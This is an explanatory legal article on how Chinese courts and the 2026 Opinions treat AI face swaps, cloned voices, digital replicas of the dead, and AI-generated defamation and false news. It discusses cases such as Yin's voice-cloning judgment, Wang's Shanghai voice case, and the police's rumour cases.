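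In a larger test, the actress Zhao Liying has sued the operator of the micro-drama platform Hongguo, its parent company and an individual. 21st Century Business Herald's *艺人起诉短剧平台维权，AI换脸侵权乱象频发* (2026) reports that a court in Beijing's Mentougou district heard the case on 10 November. According to Li Xiaopeng's *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026), Zhao alleges that dramas on the platform used her features through both swapping and blending, and that some put her likeness on their covers. Hongguo has disclosed that by October it had blocked, removed or required changes to 43,992 works suspected of infringing someone's portrait right. Li notes that these infringements were only suspected, and that the platform says it caught 99% of them through its own checks. The figure still suggests that producers often make faces that somebody thinks they recognise.

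### Cartoons, avatars and captions

A person can still be identifiable in a cartoon made from their photograph. In *Cheng v. Sun*, the court compared the anime picture with Cheng's profile photo and found a close match in face shape, pose and styling. It also considered the messages sent before and after the picture, which helped members of the group identify Cheng. Cheng did not have to be recognisable to anyone outside that group.

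Copyright law can protect a wholly invented figure. Another of the Beijing typical cases concerned two virtual humans not based directly on any real person. The companies behind them sued, and the court protected the figures as works of art.

A digital character that combines a person's name, portrait and personal traits can infringe more than portrait rights. In *He v. an AI technology company*, a bookkeeping app let users create an "AI companion" by choosing its name, picture and relationship to them, such as boyfriend or mother. Many chose He, a well-known public figure, and uploaded He's photographs. The app recommended the character to other users and supplied it with picture stickers and flirtatious lines. The court held that the name, portrait and personal traits together formed a virtual image of He, and that using them without permission infringed He's name and portrait rights. It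 also held that letting users assign the character any relationship they liked violated He's dignity and freedom, which the general personality right protects.

The companion in He's case had He's actual face. The law is less clear when someone puts a person's name under a stock cartoon that looks like nobody in particular. The cartoon would hardly count as a portrait under Article 1018, because the person is not identified by their appearance, but the claimant could rely on the right to a name instead. Article 4 is a little broader, since it covers processing a name to generate a recognisable replica and does not expressly require the person to be recognisable from the face. Cheng's case supports using context to confirm a likeness that is already visible, but goes no further.

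### What a person has agreed to

Consent must come from the person portrayed. The platform in the micro-drama case had a valid licence for the drama, but that licence did not permit it to use the actress's face. The court also held that the platform should have checked the content before showing it.

Posting pictures of oneself is not consent to a replica. Article 6 of the Opinions gives developers leeway in training, but the likeness rule contains no similar allowance. Labelling a video as AI-generated does not replace consent, because it informs the audience without giving the person portrayed a say.

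A person who has agreed to discuss AI projects may not have consented to a particular replica. In April 2026 the video platform iQiyi announced that more than a hundred performers had joined its AI artist library. Several actors named on a list circulating online, including Zhang Ruoyun and Yu Hewei, denied having licensed their faces. According to Zheng, iQiyi then said that joining the library only showed interest in discussing projects and that each use would require its own contract. On that account, a producer who generated an actor's face merely because the actor was in the library would be acting without consent.

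Private individuals now license their faces too. Beijing Daily found recruiters offering actors and models 800 to 1,000 yuan per drama, and other people about 200 yuan for a year. Many recruiters first asked for a photograph without make-up, marked "image authorisation", before sending a contract. A studio that used such a photograph would have a weak defence, because the two words do not identify a company, a drama or a period, and a court must interpret an unclear licence in favour of the person portrayed.

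The newspaper spoke to two other people who thought they had seen themselves in AI dramas. Both remembered uploading photographs to apps that retouch pictures or change a person's outfit. They could not tell whether a producer had obtained their faces through these apps, or whether anyone had obtained them at all. If a producer had used the uploaded photographs, consent to retouching would not cover turning them into characters.

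### When no consent is needed

The likeness rule applies "unless the law provides otherwise", and the main exceptions are in the Civil Code. Article 999 allows reasonable use of a person's name, likeness or personal information for news reporting and "supervision by public opinion" in the public interest. The quoted phrase means public scrutiny and criticism, for instance of officials or companies. Anyone who goes beyond reasonable use remains liable.

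Article 1020 lists five situations in which a person may reasonably act without the consent of the person portrayed:

- using a portrait that is already public for private study, enjoyment of art, classroom teaching or scientific research, as far as necessary;
- making, using or publishing a portrait where news reporting makes this unavoidable;
- making, using or publishing a portrait, as far as necessary, when a state body carries out its legal duties;
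- making, using or publishing a portrait where this is unavoidable in showing a particular public place;
- other acts that protect the public interest or the lawful interests of the person portrayed.

The list of permitted uses suits photographs better than deepfakes. A television station can show a few seconds of a deepfake when reporting that it is circulating, but it would struggle to justify making its own deepfake of a business leader, because doing so is seldom unavoidable in reporting the news.

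It is also unclear whether a lecturer may generate a new fake to show students how face swapping works, because the teaching exception mentions using an existing portrait but not making a new one. The lecturer could avoid the problem by using their own face. The last exception is the most likely to permit synthetic images. It could cover a charity that ages a photograph of a missing child to show what the child may look like now.

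### Parody and satire

None of the Code's exceptions mentions parody. A satirist who puts a film star's face on a greedy emperor needs the audience to recognise the star, and is unlikely to get the star's permission. Read literally, Article 4 therefore makes almost any AI parody of a living person unlawful. Article 1019's ban on vilifying someone's image is a further obstacle, because satire often makes its target look ridiculous. A powerful person could use these rules to suppress criticism without having to show that any of it was false.

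Judges can protect satire through the general exceptions. A clip mocking a company head over a dangerous product could count as public scrutiny under Article 999 or as an act in the public interest under Article 1020. The factors in Article 998 also let judges treat a joke about a public figure's work differently from a joke about a neighbour.

This works reasonably well for satire on public affairs, but less well for a sketch that mocks a celebrity simply to amuse people, since amusement is not obviously a public interest. It also leaves satirists unsure in advance what they may publish.

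*Cheng v. Sun* offers little help with parody, even though the Beijing Internet Court's heading for the case uses the word *egao* (spoof). Sun's pictures sexualised a private individual and made no point. None of the court's eight typical cases involves satire of a public figure, so someone planning an AI parody has to guess what a judge will consider reasonable. Making the joke obvious should help to show the clip's purpose, but would not by itself bring the clip within an exception.

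### Replicas of the dead

Huang's *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* describes "AI resurrection" as combining image reconstruction, speech synthesis, animation and interactive software to imitate someone who has died. Some people want it to preserve memories and an emotional connection, while others see a business opportunity. Huang's concerns include emotional dependence on the replica and violations of the dead person's dignity.

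Under Article 13 of the Civil Code, a person's capacity to hold rights ends at death, so the dead have no portrait right of their own. Article 994 instead lets relatives sue when someone infringes the dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. The spouse, children and parents come first, with no ranking among them. Other close relatives, who under Article 1045 are siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, can sue only if the dead person has no spouse or children and both parents have died.

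Under Article 994, a sister cannot sue while her dead brother's son is alive, even if the son has no interest in the matter. Friends and fans cannot sue at all, and once the last close relative dies, nobody can. Under a separate law for people China honours as heroes and martyrs, prosecutors can sue if there are no close relatives or the relatives do not act.

Article 4 of the Opinions applies this scheme to anyone who makes or uses a digital replica of a dead person without authority. Their conduct must also have infringed the dead person's name, likeness, reputation or similar interests. One interpretation is that any unauthorised use of the face is enough, because it infringes the interest in the likeness. The other is that relatives must show something more, such as a degrading scene or an advertisement the person never agreed to appear in.

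The second interpretation gives the added words an effect of their own, although the drafters may simply have followed the wording of Article 994. Until courts settle this, relatives would be wise to provide evidence of how the replica misused or demeaned the person. If they succeed, they can seek other remedies besides the damages that Newsgd mentions, because Article 4 refers to civil liability in general.

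The text also doesn't specify who can authorise a replica. Presumably the relatives who could otherwise sue can do so, but they may disagree. Suppose a widow orders a talking replica of her husband for his funeral and his parents object. Article 994 gives all three the same right to sue. A judge would probably consider what the replica did and who saw it, and a respectful replica shown only to mourners would be hard to call an infringement.

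The makers of a recent micro-drama, *梦回红楼*, took footage from the 1987 television version of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, extracted the facial features of 17 actors, some living and some dead, and put them into a sensational new plot. In one scene the family's elderly matriarch kneels before the young heroine, Lin Daiyu. The drama carried no notice that AI had produced it. It disappeared from the platform on the evening of 12 November 2026, after a public outcry that day, according to Zheng.

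Living members of the cast, such as Deng Jie, can sue over their portraits and need only show that viewers recognise them and that they did not consent. Chen Xiaoxu, who played Lin Daiyu, died in 2007, so any claim over her face belongs to her relatives, who could object to the use of her likeness in a commercial production. A reputation claim based on the kneeling scene would be harder, because the scene mainly distorts a fictional character and Article 994 protects only the actress.

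## When a cloned voice is unlawful

Under Article 4 of the Opinions, courts will uphold a claim against anyone who, without a person's consent, uses that person's voice as training material and imitates their timbre, intonation and manner of speaking to generate a synthetic voice that identifies them. As with faces, this rule applies unless another law provides otherwise.

### The elements of the rule

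The phrase "training material" (*xunlian yuliao*) does not clearly cover every voice clone, because some are made without training on the victim's voice. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers by running recordings through it, and a system already trained on other speakers may need only a short clip of the victim as a sample. A defendant could argue that the clip was never training material, but this would probably fail because the clip serves the same purpose. The claimant could also rely on the Civil Code, whose ban on forging a likeness with software extends to voices and does not mention training.

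Timbre is what makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch. Intonation is the rise and fall of the voice, and manner of speaking includes accent, pace and stress. The list ends with *deng* ("and the like"), and courts have not required detailed proof of every item. In a Hangzhou case described below, the court relied on intonation and manner of speaking, while the expert evidence in a Shanghai case mainly measured timbre.

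Unlike the likeness rule, the voice rule does not mention use or publication. Its wording therefore covers a man who clones his former wife's voice and plays the result only to himself.

The Code's exceptions for portraits, such as the one for news reporting, apply to voices as far as the two are alike. Labeling a video "non-commercial" does not exempt a cloned voice in it, because the rule applies whether or not anyone profits from the clone.

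### Training without a recognisable result

The rule's wording covers only a defendant who uses a voice as material, imitates it and produces speech that identifies the speaker. It does not forbid all training on a voice without permission. Newsgd likewise describes the violation as training a model to produce a recognisable imitation. A developer who trains a model on ten thousand speakers does not meet these conditions if the model sounds like none of them.

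One of those speakers might still argue that the developer "used" their voice within the meaning of Article 1019 of the Code, which applies to voices by reference. That reading is possible but weak, because the portrait rules protect a person's control over how others see or hear them, and nobody hears anything during training. In Liao's case over face-swap templates, the portrait claim failed but the personal information claim succeeded. An objection to training alone likewise fits better under the rules on personal information, which Article 6 of the Opinions applies to AI models.

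### The Yin case

The Beijing Internet Court gave the leading judgment on cloned voices on 23 April 2024, more than two years before the Opinions. Yin, a voice actor, discovered that works Yin had not recorded were circulating on several well-known apps in Yin's voice. China Daily describes them as audiobooks, while WIPO refers to videos that users had posted on short-video platforms. Yin compared voices and traced the speech to a text-to-speech product, which reads out whatever a user types.

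A media company had commissioned Yin to make a sound recording and owned the copyright in it. According to National Law Review's translation of the official case summary, the media company gave the audio to a software company under a data agreement that allowed the software company to use, copy and modify it for commercial or non-commercial purposes. The software company built the text-to-speech product from that one recording and sold it on another firm's cloud platform. An app company obtained the product through a purchasing company and connected it to its app without altering the voice.

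Yin sued all five companies. The court ordered the following:

| Company | Its part in the chain | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recording and licensed it for AI use | Compensation, jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Made the synthetic voice | Written apology and compensation |
| Cloud company | Ran the platform that sold the product | Nothing |
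| Purchasing company | Bought the product for the app company | Nothing |
| App company | Offered the voice to its users | Written apology |

The court first asked whether protection of a human voice extends to a synthetic one. It reasoned that a voice is distinctive and stable enough to make listeners think of a particular person. A synthetic voice has the same effect if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can link it to that person by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The software company had used only Yin's voice, and the judges found the synthetic voice highly consistent with hers when they compared the two in court.

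The media company and the software company argued that they had permission. The media company owned the recording, so it could license others to copy or sell it. But the software company needed Yin's own consent for a synthetic voice that could read out sentences not on the recording, however broadly the media company worded its licence. The Beijing Internet Court's case summary states that copyright in the recording does not include the right to let others use the speaker's voice for AI.

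The other three companies paid nothing because they were not at fault. WIPO explains that the app company did not know the product was unauthorised, had paid a reasonable price and could reasonably assume that somebody had obtained permission. Yin had also asked for an order to stop the infringement, but the companies had already withdrawn the products. The remaining two companies had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan in total.

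The published accounts differ on who infringed Yin's voice interests. The Beijing court's summary names the media and software companies, WIPO's account adds the app company, and the Supreme People's Court's version lists all five defendants. The app company's apology is easier to explain if the company infringed without being at fault, because Article 1165 of the Code requires fault for ordinary compensation, but an infringer can owe other remedies without it. On that view, an innocent buyer of a cloned voice can avoid damages but must still stop using the voice.

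### Later cases on consent and ownership

The Supreme People's Court published six typical cases on online violations of personality rights on 12 June 2025. China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025) shows that the voice-cloning case was again Yin's. The Beijing Internet Court's September 2025 set added a new voice-cloning case, brought by Li, who is well known in education and parenting.

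In 2024 Li found videos promoting a media company's books on family education. They used footage from Li's lectures and a synthetic voice very close to Li's, and an online promoter had posted them on the company's behalf. The court found that the videos infringed Li's portrait right and voice interests. Although the promoter had posted them, the company had to apologise and pay compensation because it profited from the videos, was able to review them and had not checked whether Li had agreed.

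Luo Jingyi's *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (2026) reports a judgment from Hangzhou's Binjiang district about Zhou, a former "virtual artist" at a culture company that cloned Zhou's voice. Zhou's contract gave the company all intellectual property and other property rights arising from the work. In August 2023, the company asked Zhou to record material for a project whose title included the words "voice use and AI training", saying it urgently needed the recordings for an internal test. Zhou asked about a contract and a fee but never got a clear answer.

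Zhou left the company in September 2024 and soon found that a virtual character was speaking in Zhou's voice in livestreams, shopping-centre displays and items on the games platform Steam. The court held that the contract's intellectual property clause did not cover personality interests. The company's earlier talks with Zhou also showed that it knew it needed separate permission. The company had to stop using the voice, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan, a fifth of what Zhou had claimed.

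The judgment in Zhou's case goes a little further than Yin's on consent. Yin did not know that anyone would build a synthetic voice from the recording, whereas Zhou recorded material for a project openly labelled as AI training. The court still found that helping with an internal test was not consent to a public character using Zhou's voice. A company that wants a voice for a product should therefore get consent for the product, not just for the recording session.

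Game companies may have a claim of their own over a character's voice. miHoYo, whose affiliate runs *Genshin Impact* in China, found that a voice-changing app was selling voice packs copied from 63 of the game's characters. The packs let users sound like those characters in live chat. The app's operator admitted training its model on the game's audio mixed with other voices, but argued that the law protected only the identifiable voices of real people.

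The Paper's *上海首例涉AI声音仿冒不正当竞争案* (2026) reports that a court in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered the operator of an AI voice changer to pay miHoYo 750,000 yuan on 30 June 2026. The claim rested on copyright and unfair competition, not personality rights. Players associated the voices with miHoYo's game, so they could mistake the voice packs for licensed products. Li Zhenwu, a lawyer interviewed in 吴's *米哈游诉AI变声软件判赔75万元，律师：角色声音可作商业标识* (2026), thinks the voice actors could still bring their own claims over the same model. They would have to show that listeners recognise the actor and not only the character, which could be hard for an adult who plays a child in a high-pitched voice.

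### How courts decide that a voice is recognisable

The judges in Yin's case compared the voices themselves, while those in Li's case also considered the setting. The video sold parenting books and showed Li's face, which made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li. A court has much less evidence linking a synthetic voice to a person when the voice is used on its own.

Shanghai judges faced this problem in the city's first case on an AI-generated voice. The claimant, a voice actor named in reports as Wang Lin, published her work on an app. In January 2025 a friend asked whether she had made an advertisement for a company, because an online promotion seemed to use her voice to congratulate winners and direct them to the next stage. Wang had never said those words. She had a notary preserve the audio and sued for 300,000 yuan.

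The company admitted that its own AI had produced the speech. It said that the training material came from a huge voice library, that nothing proved Wang's voice was in it, and that the staff who knew the details had left.

More than a dozen judges and assistants at the Changning District Court met in August 2025 to discuss whether to order expert testing. Shanghai Observer's *当AI“说”出你的声音，该怎么证明被侵权了？* (2026) describes the debate in detail. Some thought that Wang had not produced enough evidence and should lose. Others would have compared the voices by ear, much as courts compare a disputed picture with a claimant's face. Everyone could hear the resemblance, but the objection was that a trained voice actor can produce many different voices, so a resemblance does not rule out another source. More than two-thirds favoured testing.

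Wang hesitated because she had to pay for the test in advance and travel to Shanghai to record a sample. The company would cover the cost of the expensive report only if she won. Otherwise, it would add to her losses.

The experts had experience with ordinary voice comparison but not with this kind of AI case. They could not obtain the training data, so they compared the promotion's audio with Wang's new recording. They measured 28 features of the formants, which are the frequencies that a speaker's throat and mouth amplify. The two voices differed by less than 10% on 24 features, and by less than 5.36% on 16 of those. The report also put the similar or highly similar portion at 90%. The news accounts do not explain the calculation, and the figure does not match the share of features that differed by less than 10%, which is about 86%.

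The experts did not say whether the synthetic voice came from Wang. Their figures show that the two voices were close, but not how unusual that is. If many women of Wang's age would be about as close to the synthetic voice, the figures would be weak evidence that it came from her. A better test would also compare the synthetic voice with the voices of similar speakers, but the press accounts mention no such comparison.

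The trial court nonetheless found for Wang in the first half of 2026 and awarded 50,000 yuan. Both sides appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 29 September, three weeks after the Opinions came out, KNews reported in *配音员声音被AI“偷”走，上海首例AI合成声音侵权案终审宣判* (2026). The appeal court described the infringement in almost the same words as Article 4.

Expert testing is likely to remain supporting evidence. In the *Genshin* case, the experts concluded only that they "tended" to find the app's sample speech and the original voices the same. Li Zhenwu told 吴 that such findings on AI voices are probably only a reference for the judge. This seems right, because the legal test depends on listeners. Software might rate two voices as close when no one would confuse them, or find many differences between a voice and an impression that can fool listeners.

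### Voices that few people know

Article 4 of the Opinions does not require a person to be famous. But the Beijing court defined a recognisable voice as one by which people can identify the speaker after hearing it repeatedly or over a long time. Applied literally to the general public, this test would exclude nearly everyone, because strangers cannot identify a voice they have never heard.

In the Yin judgment, the court avoided that result by also accepting recognition by the public in a relevant field. WIPO translates the Chinese as the public "within a certain scope". For a schoolteacher, the relevant listeners could be pupils, parents and colleagues. The same court took a similar approach to pictures in *Cheng v. Sun*, where recognition by members of a WeChat group was enough. This approach could easily extend to a cloned voice message that only a victim's relatives would recognise,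 though none of the voice judgments discussed here concerns one.

Wang's case also helps people whose voices are not well known. The appeal court found the synthetic voice similar enough to Wang's for ordinary members of the public to connect it with her. But in deciding compensation, it noted that she did not attract much attention online. Most people who heard the promotion could not have known whose voice it was. Both findings can be right only if the court asked whether people who heard both voices would match them, not whether they already knew Wang's voice.

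That version of the test is fairer to private individuals, but it makes chance similarity a bigger problem, because among many millions of speakers, some will sound very alike to a stranger. Evidence from people who recognised the voice without prompting, as Wang's friend did, can therefore help a claimant whose voice is not widely known, as can older recordings for comparison. Evidence that the defendant had access to the voice also matters more. A former colleague who received dozens of voice messages from the claimant is a far more likely source of a clone than a company that has never dealt with them.

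### Clones made without the victim's recordings

The court inferred, without direct proof, that the Shanghai company had trained its system on Wang's voice, because she had published her work where the company could have obtained it and the synthetic voice was very similar to hers. The trial judges borrowed this reasoning from copyright law, where access to a work and substantial similarity can together be enough to suggest copying. The company then had to offer evidence of another source, and the court did not accept the departure of its staff as an adequate answer.

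Wu Dan, the appeal judge, drew a broader conclusion in comments published by KNews, saying that the central test is whether the voice is recognisable, not how the technology produced it. Read literally, this would make a company liable even if it could prove that it had never used the claimant's voice. The judgment did not go that far. The company lost partly because it could not show that its material was lawful or that it had not used Wang's vocal features, which implies that good records might have changed the outcome.

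If a company hires an impressionist to imitate a famous comedian and trains a model only on the impressionist's voice, the voice rule in Article 4 does not apply, because the comedian's voice was not the training material. The comedian could instead argue under Articles 1019 and 1023 of the Code that the company used software to forge the comedian's voice. The impressionist's consent covers only the impressionist's own voice. The comedian's argument is strong because the company asked for an imitation, and it would be stronger if the company also put the comedian's name on the product.

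The claim is much weaker if the company chose an actor for a warm, low voice and the result happened to resemble the comedian. The actor must be free to sell recordings of their natural voice. Xu Hongtao, a judge in the *Genshin* case, said in *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚 AI变声服务如何越了界？* (Han Xueying and Yang Songtao, 2026) that the law allows reasonable imitation based on common vocal techniques and basic qualities of a voice. Xu was speaking about unfair competition, but personality rights need the same limit, because otherwise a well-known person with a husky voice could object to anyone else's husky voice.

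Mixing several people's recordings makes the source harder to prove, but the resulting voice may still be unlawful. The *Genshin* app's operator had combined about a minute of character audio with other material, and the experts still found a likely match. If listeners can identify one person in a blended voice, that person's recordings are part of the training material and the rule in Article 4 applies. The claim over voice interests fails if listeners cannot identify anyone, however many recordings the developer used.

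### Training on a public interview

Article 6 of the Opinions is more favorable to developers. It applies an allowance in the Personal Information Protection Law to AI training, so developers may use personal information that the person or someone else lawfully made public. As under that law, the use must be reasonable, the person must not have clearly refused, and training with a major effect on the person's rights and interests requires consent.

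Judges consider how sensitive the information is, what the person could have expected when it became public, whether the use is necessary and appropriate for what the model does, and how the use might affect the person.

For example, a heart surgeon might give an hour-long podcast interview and agree to its publication, so the recording is lawfully public. A developer might then add it to thousands of hours of speech to train a system that turns speech into text. The system requires many voices, but not hers in particular, and does not generate speech. Unless she has clearly refused, this use is probably within reasonable limits. The effect on her is slight, even though she might not have thought about speech recognition when she gave the interview.

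A model that produces speech is a harder case. If it learns pronunciation from thousands of people and offers only invented voices, the developer still has a good argument under Article 6. That argument weakens if users can generate the surgeon's voice by typing her name. The developer would then have to explain why a general speech model needed to keep the features that identify her, and a court could reasonably find that the effect on her was major.

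Building a model specifically to speak as the surgeon falls outside the allowance on almost any reading. The developer wants her recording because it identifies her, and the model could use her voice to give medical advice she would never give. Someone who agrees to an interview expects people to listen to it and quote it, not to use it to generate statements she never made. The developer would need her consent, and probably the separate consent that the Personal Information Protection Law requires for biometric data.

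Article 6 also deals only with claims over personal information. The voice rule in Article 4 has no exception for public recordings, so a recognisable clone of the surgeon infringes her voice interests even if the developer collected the interview lawfully. A public recording can help the speaker in a voice claim. Wang's published work was part of her evidence that the company could have obtained her voice.

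If the surgeon does not want developers to use the interview, she can say so when the podcast publishes it. Article 6 does not prescribe a form for refusal, but a notice beside the recording would be clearer than a remark halfway through it. A developer who trained on the interview anyway could not rely on the general allowance and would need another legal basis. The podcast company might also have a separate copyright complaint, which the Opinions do not settle.

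## False statements and AI-generated false news

The likeness and voice rules apply whatever the replica is made to say or do. Article 4 of the Opinions also has a separate rule for damage to reputation. If someone operates a synthetic figure or voice that identifies a real individual, and uses it for improper acts or untrue statements that lower the standing of that individual "or others", the court is to find an infringement of the right to reputation.

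### The elements of the reputation rule

The claimant has to show that the figure or voice identifies a real person, that the defendant operated it, that it did something improper or said something untrue, and that this harmed someone's reputation. The defendant must also have been at fault, which will seldom be in doubt when they knowingly wrote a false statement for another person's likeness to deliver.

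The Chinese verb for "operate", *caokong*, means to control or manipulate, so it better describes someone who writes the script for a digital replica than someone who only forwards the finished clip. A person who forwards the clip can still be liable under Article 1024 of the Civil Code, which applies regardless of the technology used.

The rule requires either an improper act or an untrue statement, so a fake that contains no statement can be enough, as with a synthetic video of a teacher taking a bribe or most face-swapped pornography. The Opinions do not define "improper", but the word presumably covers conduct that would make people think less of the person if it were real. The rule does not expressly require viewers to believe the scene, but if nobody did, the claimant will find it harder to show that their reputation suffered.

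A deepfake can be untrue because its content is false or because the person shown never said it. Suppose a deepfake shows a mayor announcing that a local factory is dumping waste in the river, and the factory is in fact doing so. The factory has no good claim for damage to its reputation, because the accusation is true. The mayor never made the announcement, but this harms the mayor's reputation only if people think less of a mayor for making it. The mayor would have a stronger claim over the use of their face and voice.

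Article 4 does not settle whether a deepfake that expresses an opinion contains an untrue statement. If a deepfake of a food critic calls a restaurant the worst in the city, the verdict is neither true nor false in the ordinary sense, but the clip falsely attributes it to the critic. Customers may stay away because they trust the critic, so the restaurant has a reasonable argument that the clip contains an untrue statement.

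Someone other than the victim must also see or hear the fake, because reputation is what other people think of a person. In *Cheng v. Sun*, the finding on reputation covered the pictures posted to the group, not those sent to Cheng alone. The audience need not be large, since a single call to an employer in a cloned voice could get someone fired.

### Why consent to the replica does not excuse the lie

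Unlike the likeness and voice rules, the reputation rule does not mention consent. For example, an actress might license a digital replica of herself to a dairy company for advertisements, and the company might then have the replica falsely claim that a rival's milk powder has made babies ill.

The actress's likeness claim depends on what the licence covers. Her reputation claim doesn't depend on the licence, because she agreed to advertise milk and never agreed to accuse anyone of poisoning babies. A clause allowing the replica to appear in "any content" would probably not help the company much, because courts read unclear licences in the actress's favour and she cannot waive her right to reputation.

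If the actress had read and approved the script, she could hardly complain about its effect on her own reputation. The rival could still complain, because nothing she signed can bind it, and it might well sue her too.

### When the replica defames someone else

The rival dairy can sue because Article 4 covers damage to the standing of "others", which can include companies. People's Court Daily shortened the phrase to "others" in its summary of the rule, so readers can easily miss that two different claimants can sue over the same clip.

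The actress has to show that viewers recognise her. The dairy has no claim over her face, so it has to show that viewers took the accusation to be about its milk powder, that the accusation was untrue and that its reputation suffered.

Many false statements attributed to real people involve no synthetic face or voice. On 24 November 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber police published ten cases of online rumours made with AI in *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026). In one, a disgruntled fan surnamed Wang used AI to forge a picture of a post on a performer's social media account, in which the performer seemed to protest that a show had been stopped. Police gave Wang an administrative penalty, a sanction short of a criminal charge.

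A forged screenshot is neither a digital figure nor a voice, so the reputation rule in Article 4 does not clearly cover it. The performer could instead rely on the right to a name and on Article 1024. Anyone identifiable as having stopped the show might also have a claim if viewers thought less of them for it.

### False news about an identifiable person or company

Most false news does not copy anyone's face or voice. A chatbot can write an article accusing a named restaurant of serving spoiled meat, and an image generator can make a fake picture of the kitchen. The restaurant would sue under Articles 1024 to 1028 of the Civil Code, which apply equally whether a person or a machine wrote the article.

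Article 1025 protects people who harm someone's reputation while reporting news or scrutinising conduct in the public interest. They lose this protection if they invent or distort facts, demean someone with insulting language, or fail to make reasonable checks on seriously inaccurate material that others supplied. A person who generates a false story is inventing facts, and the duty to check matters for accounts and newspapers that republish the story.

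Suppose a local news account receives a clip in which the owner of a factory seems to admit selling contaminated cooking oil. The account publishes it, and the clip turns out to be a deepfake. Article 1026 lists what a judge should consider in deciding whether the account made reasonable checks:

- how credible the source was;
- whether the account investigated content that was obviously likely to cause a dispute;
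- how time-sensitive the content was;
- how closely the content related to public order and good morals;
- how likely the victim's reputation was to suffer;
- whether the account was able to check, and what checking would have cost.

An anonymous upload and an apparent confession to a crime both count against the account. The danger to people's health counts in its favour, because a warning about contaminated oil is urgent. The last factor, the ability to verify the video, may often decide the matter. Someone who runs an account alone can telephone the factory even if they cannot afford forensic analysis.

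Article 1026 does not mention AI, but AI changes what counts as a reasonable check. A journalist has less excuse for trusting a convincing video now that forging one is cheap than when it was expensive. A reporter who repeats a chatbot's claim that a named official has a criminal conviction is in a similar position, since chatbots are known to invent such claims. Whether the company behind the chatbot is also liable depends on the separate rules for AI service providers.

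Under Article 1027, which covers fiction, a novelist or filmmaker can be liable for a work that depicts a real, specific person and insults or defames them. They are not liable if the work does not depict a specific person and some of the plot merely resembles a real person's life.

The model Qihai, who accused the makers of *Peach Blossom Hairpin* of giving Qihai's face to a violent villain, could try to use this article alongside Article 4. The villain's conduct is certainly improper, but the producer would answer that viewers do not blame a model for what a fictional character does. That argument is a serious obstacle to a reputation claim, though not to Qihai's portrait claim.

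Under Article 1028, anyone with evidence that a newspaper, website or other media outlet has published something untrue that harms their reputation can ask the outlet to correct or delete it promptly. They do not have to sue first or show that the outlet was careless. A correction has an advantage over deletion because it can reach readers who already believe the story. It is less clear whether a private social media account with a large following counts as a media outlet.

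### False news that alarms the public

In another of the ministry's cases, a man surnamed Ma used AI to make a video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon collapsing while crowds fled. He added that people were safer staying at home. Another person, surnamed Wu, used AI to depict a flood at a night market in Guangzhou, with the water almost as high as the power lines. According to the police, both wanted followers.

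A viewer whom the flood video frightened has no personality claim, because the video does not show or name them or say anything about them. Public law deals with such cases instead. The main provisions are these:

| Provision | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public Security Administration Punishments Law, Article 29 | Deliberately spreading rumours, falsely reporting a danger, epidemic, disaster or police incident, or otherwise deliberately disturbing public order | 5 to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases, up to 5 days or a fine |
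| Criminal Law, Article 291-1 | Inventing a danger, epidemic, disaster or police incident and spreading the story, or spreading it knowing it is false, where this seriously disturbs social order | Up to 3 years in prison; 3 to 7 years if the consequences are serious |
| Criminal Law, Article 221 | Inventing and spreading falsehoods that damage a business's or product's reputation, where the loss is heavy or the circumstances are otherwise serious | Up to 2 years in prison, a fine, or both |
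| Criminal Law, Article 293 | Causing serious public disorder by inventing false information and spreading it online, or by knowingly spreading it | Normally up to 5 years in prison |

Police can impose detention under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law without a trial. The current version, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for spreading rumours from 500 to 1,000 yuan and added the word "deliberately" to the offence.

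Article 293 is an old offence usually translated as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". It does not mention online information, but the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecuting authority extended it to false information on the internet in a 2013 judicial interpretation. The legislature added the narrower offence in Article 291-1 in 2015.

Police treated three of the ten AI cases as criminal and seven as administrative. In the criminal cases, which included those of Ma and Wu, police took what Chinese law calls compulsory measures, such as detention or bail during an investigation. These measures are not convictions. The third criminal case involved a man who generated pictures of himself in police uniform with police cars behind him.

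A user surnamed Cao generated a report that norovirus had closed schools in four provinces. Cao received only an administrative penalty, although Article 291-1 expressly covers epidemics, so a story's subject does not by itself determine which group a case falls into. The groups presumably differ in how seriously the stories disturbed public order, but the ministry did not give viewing figures or explain the distinction.

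False news that alarms the public can also harm a specific person or company. The company that runs the Zhangjiajie bridge could sue under Article 1024, arguing that Ma's video damaged its reputation, whatever happens in the criminal investigation. The makers of another fake video, about a "poisoned rice" production line in Hubei, are safer from a civil suit if the video named no producer. Hubei has many rice growers, and any one of them would struggle to show that viewers thought the accusation was about them.

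One of the stories could hardly have defamed anyone, because its subject did not exist. A user surnamed Zhou used AI to invent a university entrance examination candidate who expected 715 points, received 299 and found someone else's handwriting on the papers. The police penalised Zhou for disrupting the order of admissions and examinations.

### Whether the Opinions deal with false news

None of Articles 9 to 24 deals specifically with false news. Xinhua listed "AI-generated false information" among the subjects of the Opinions, but its report described damaging claims about individuals and errors by AI systems, not fabricated news of events such as fires or epidemics.

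Articles 9 to 11, which cover consumers, defective AI products and vehicles, apply to some commercial deception. Buyers can claim punitive damages if a seller defrauds them with an AI imitation of a celebrity, and carmakers can be liable for misleading claims about automated driving. Under the Consumer Protection Law, punitive damages for fraud are three times the price of the goods, with a minimum of 500 yuan.

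In one of the ministry's cases, a man surnamed Xing used a public figure's likeness without permission to sell goods in livestreams and received an administrative penalty. If his sales pitch was fraudulent, his customers could also sue for punitive damages. The public figure could sue over the use of the likeness, and for harm to their reputation if the goods were bad enough to embarrass them.

The intellectual property articles (12 to 16) mention false advertising and faked traffic figures as forms of unfair competition. Articles 17 to 19 deal with litigation, including forged evidence. Zhao notes that the last four articles call for courts to coordinate with internet regulators, police, prosecutors and market regulators.

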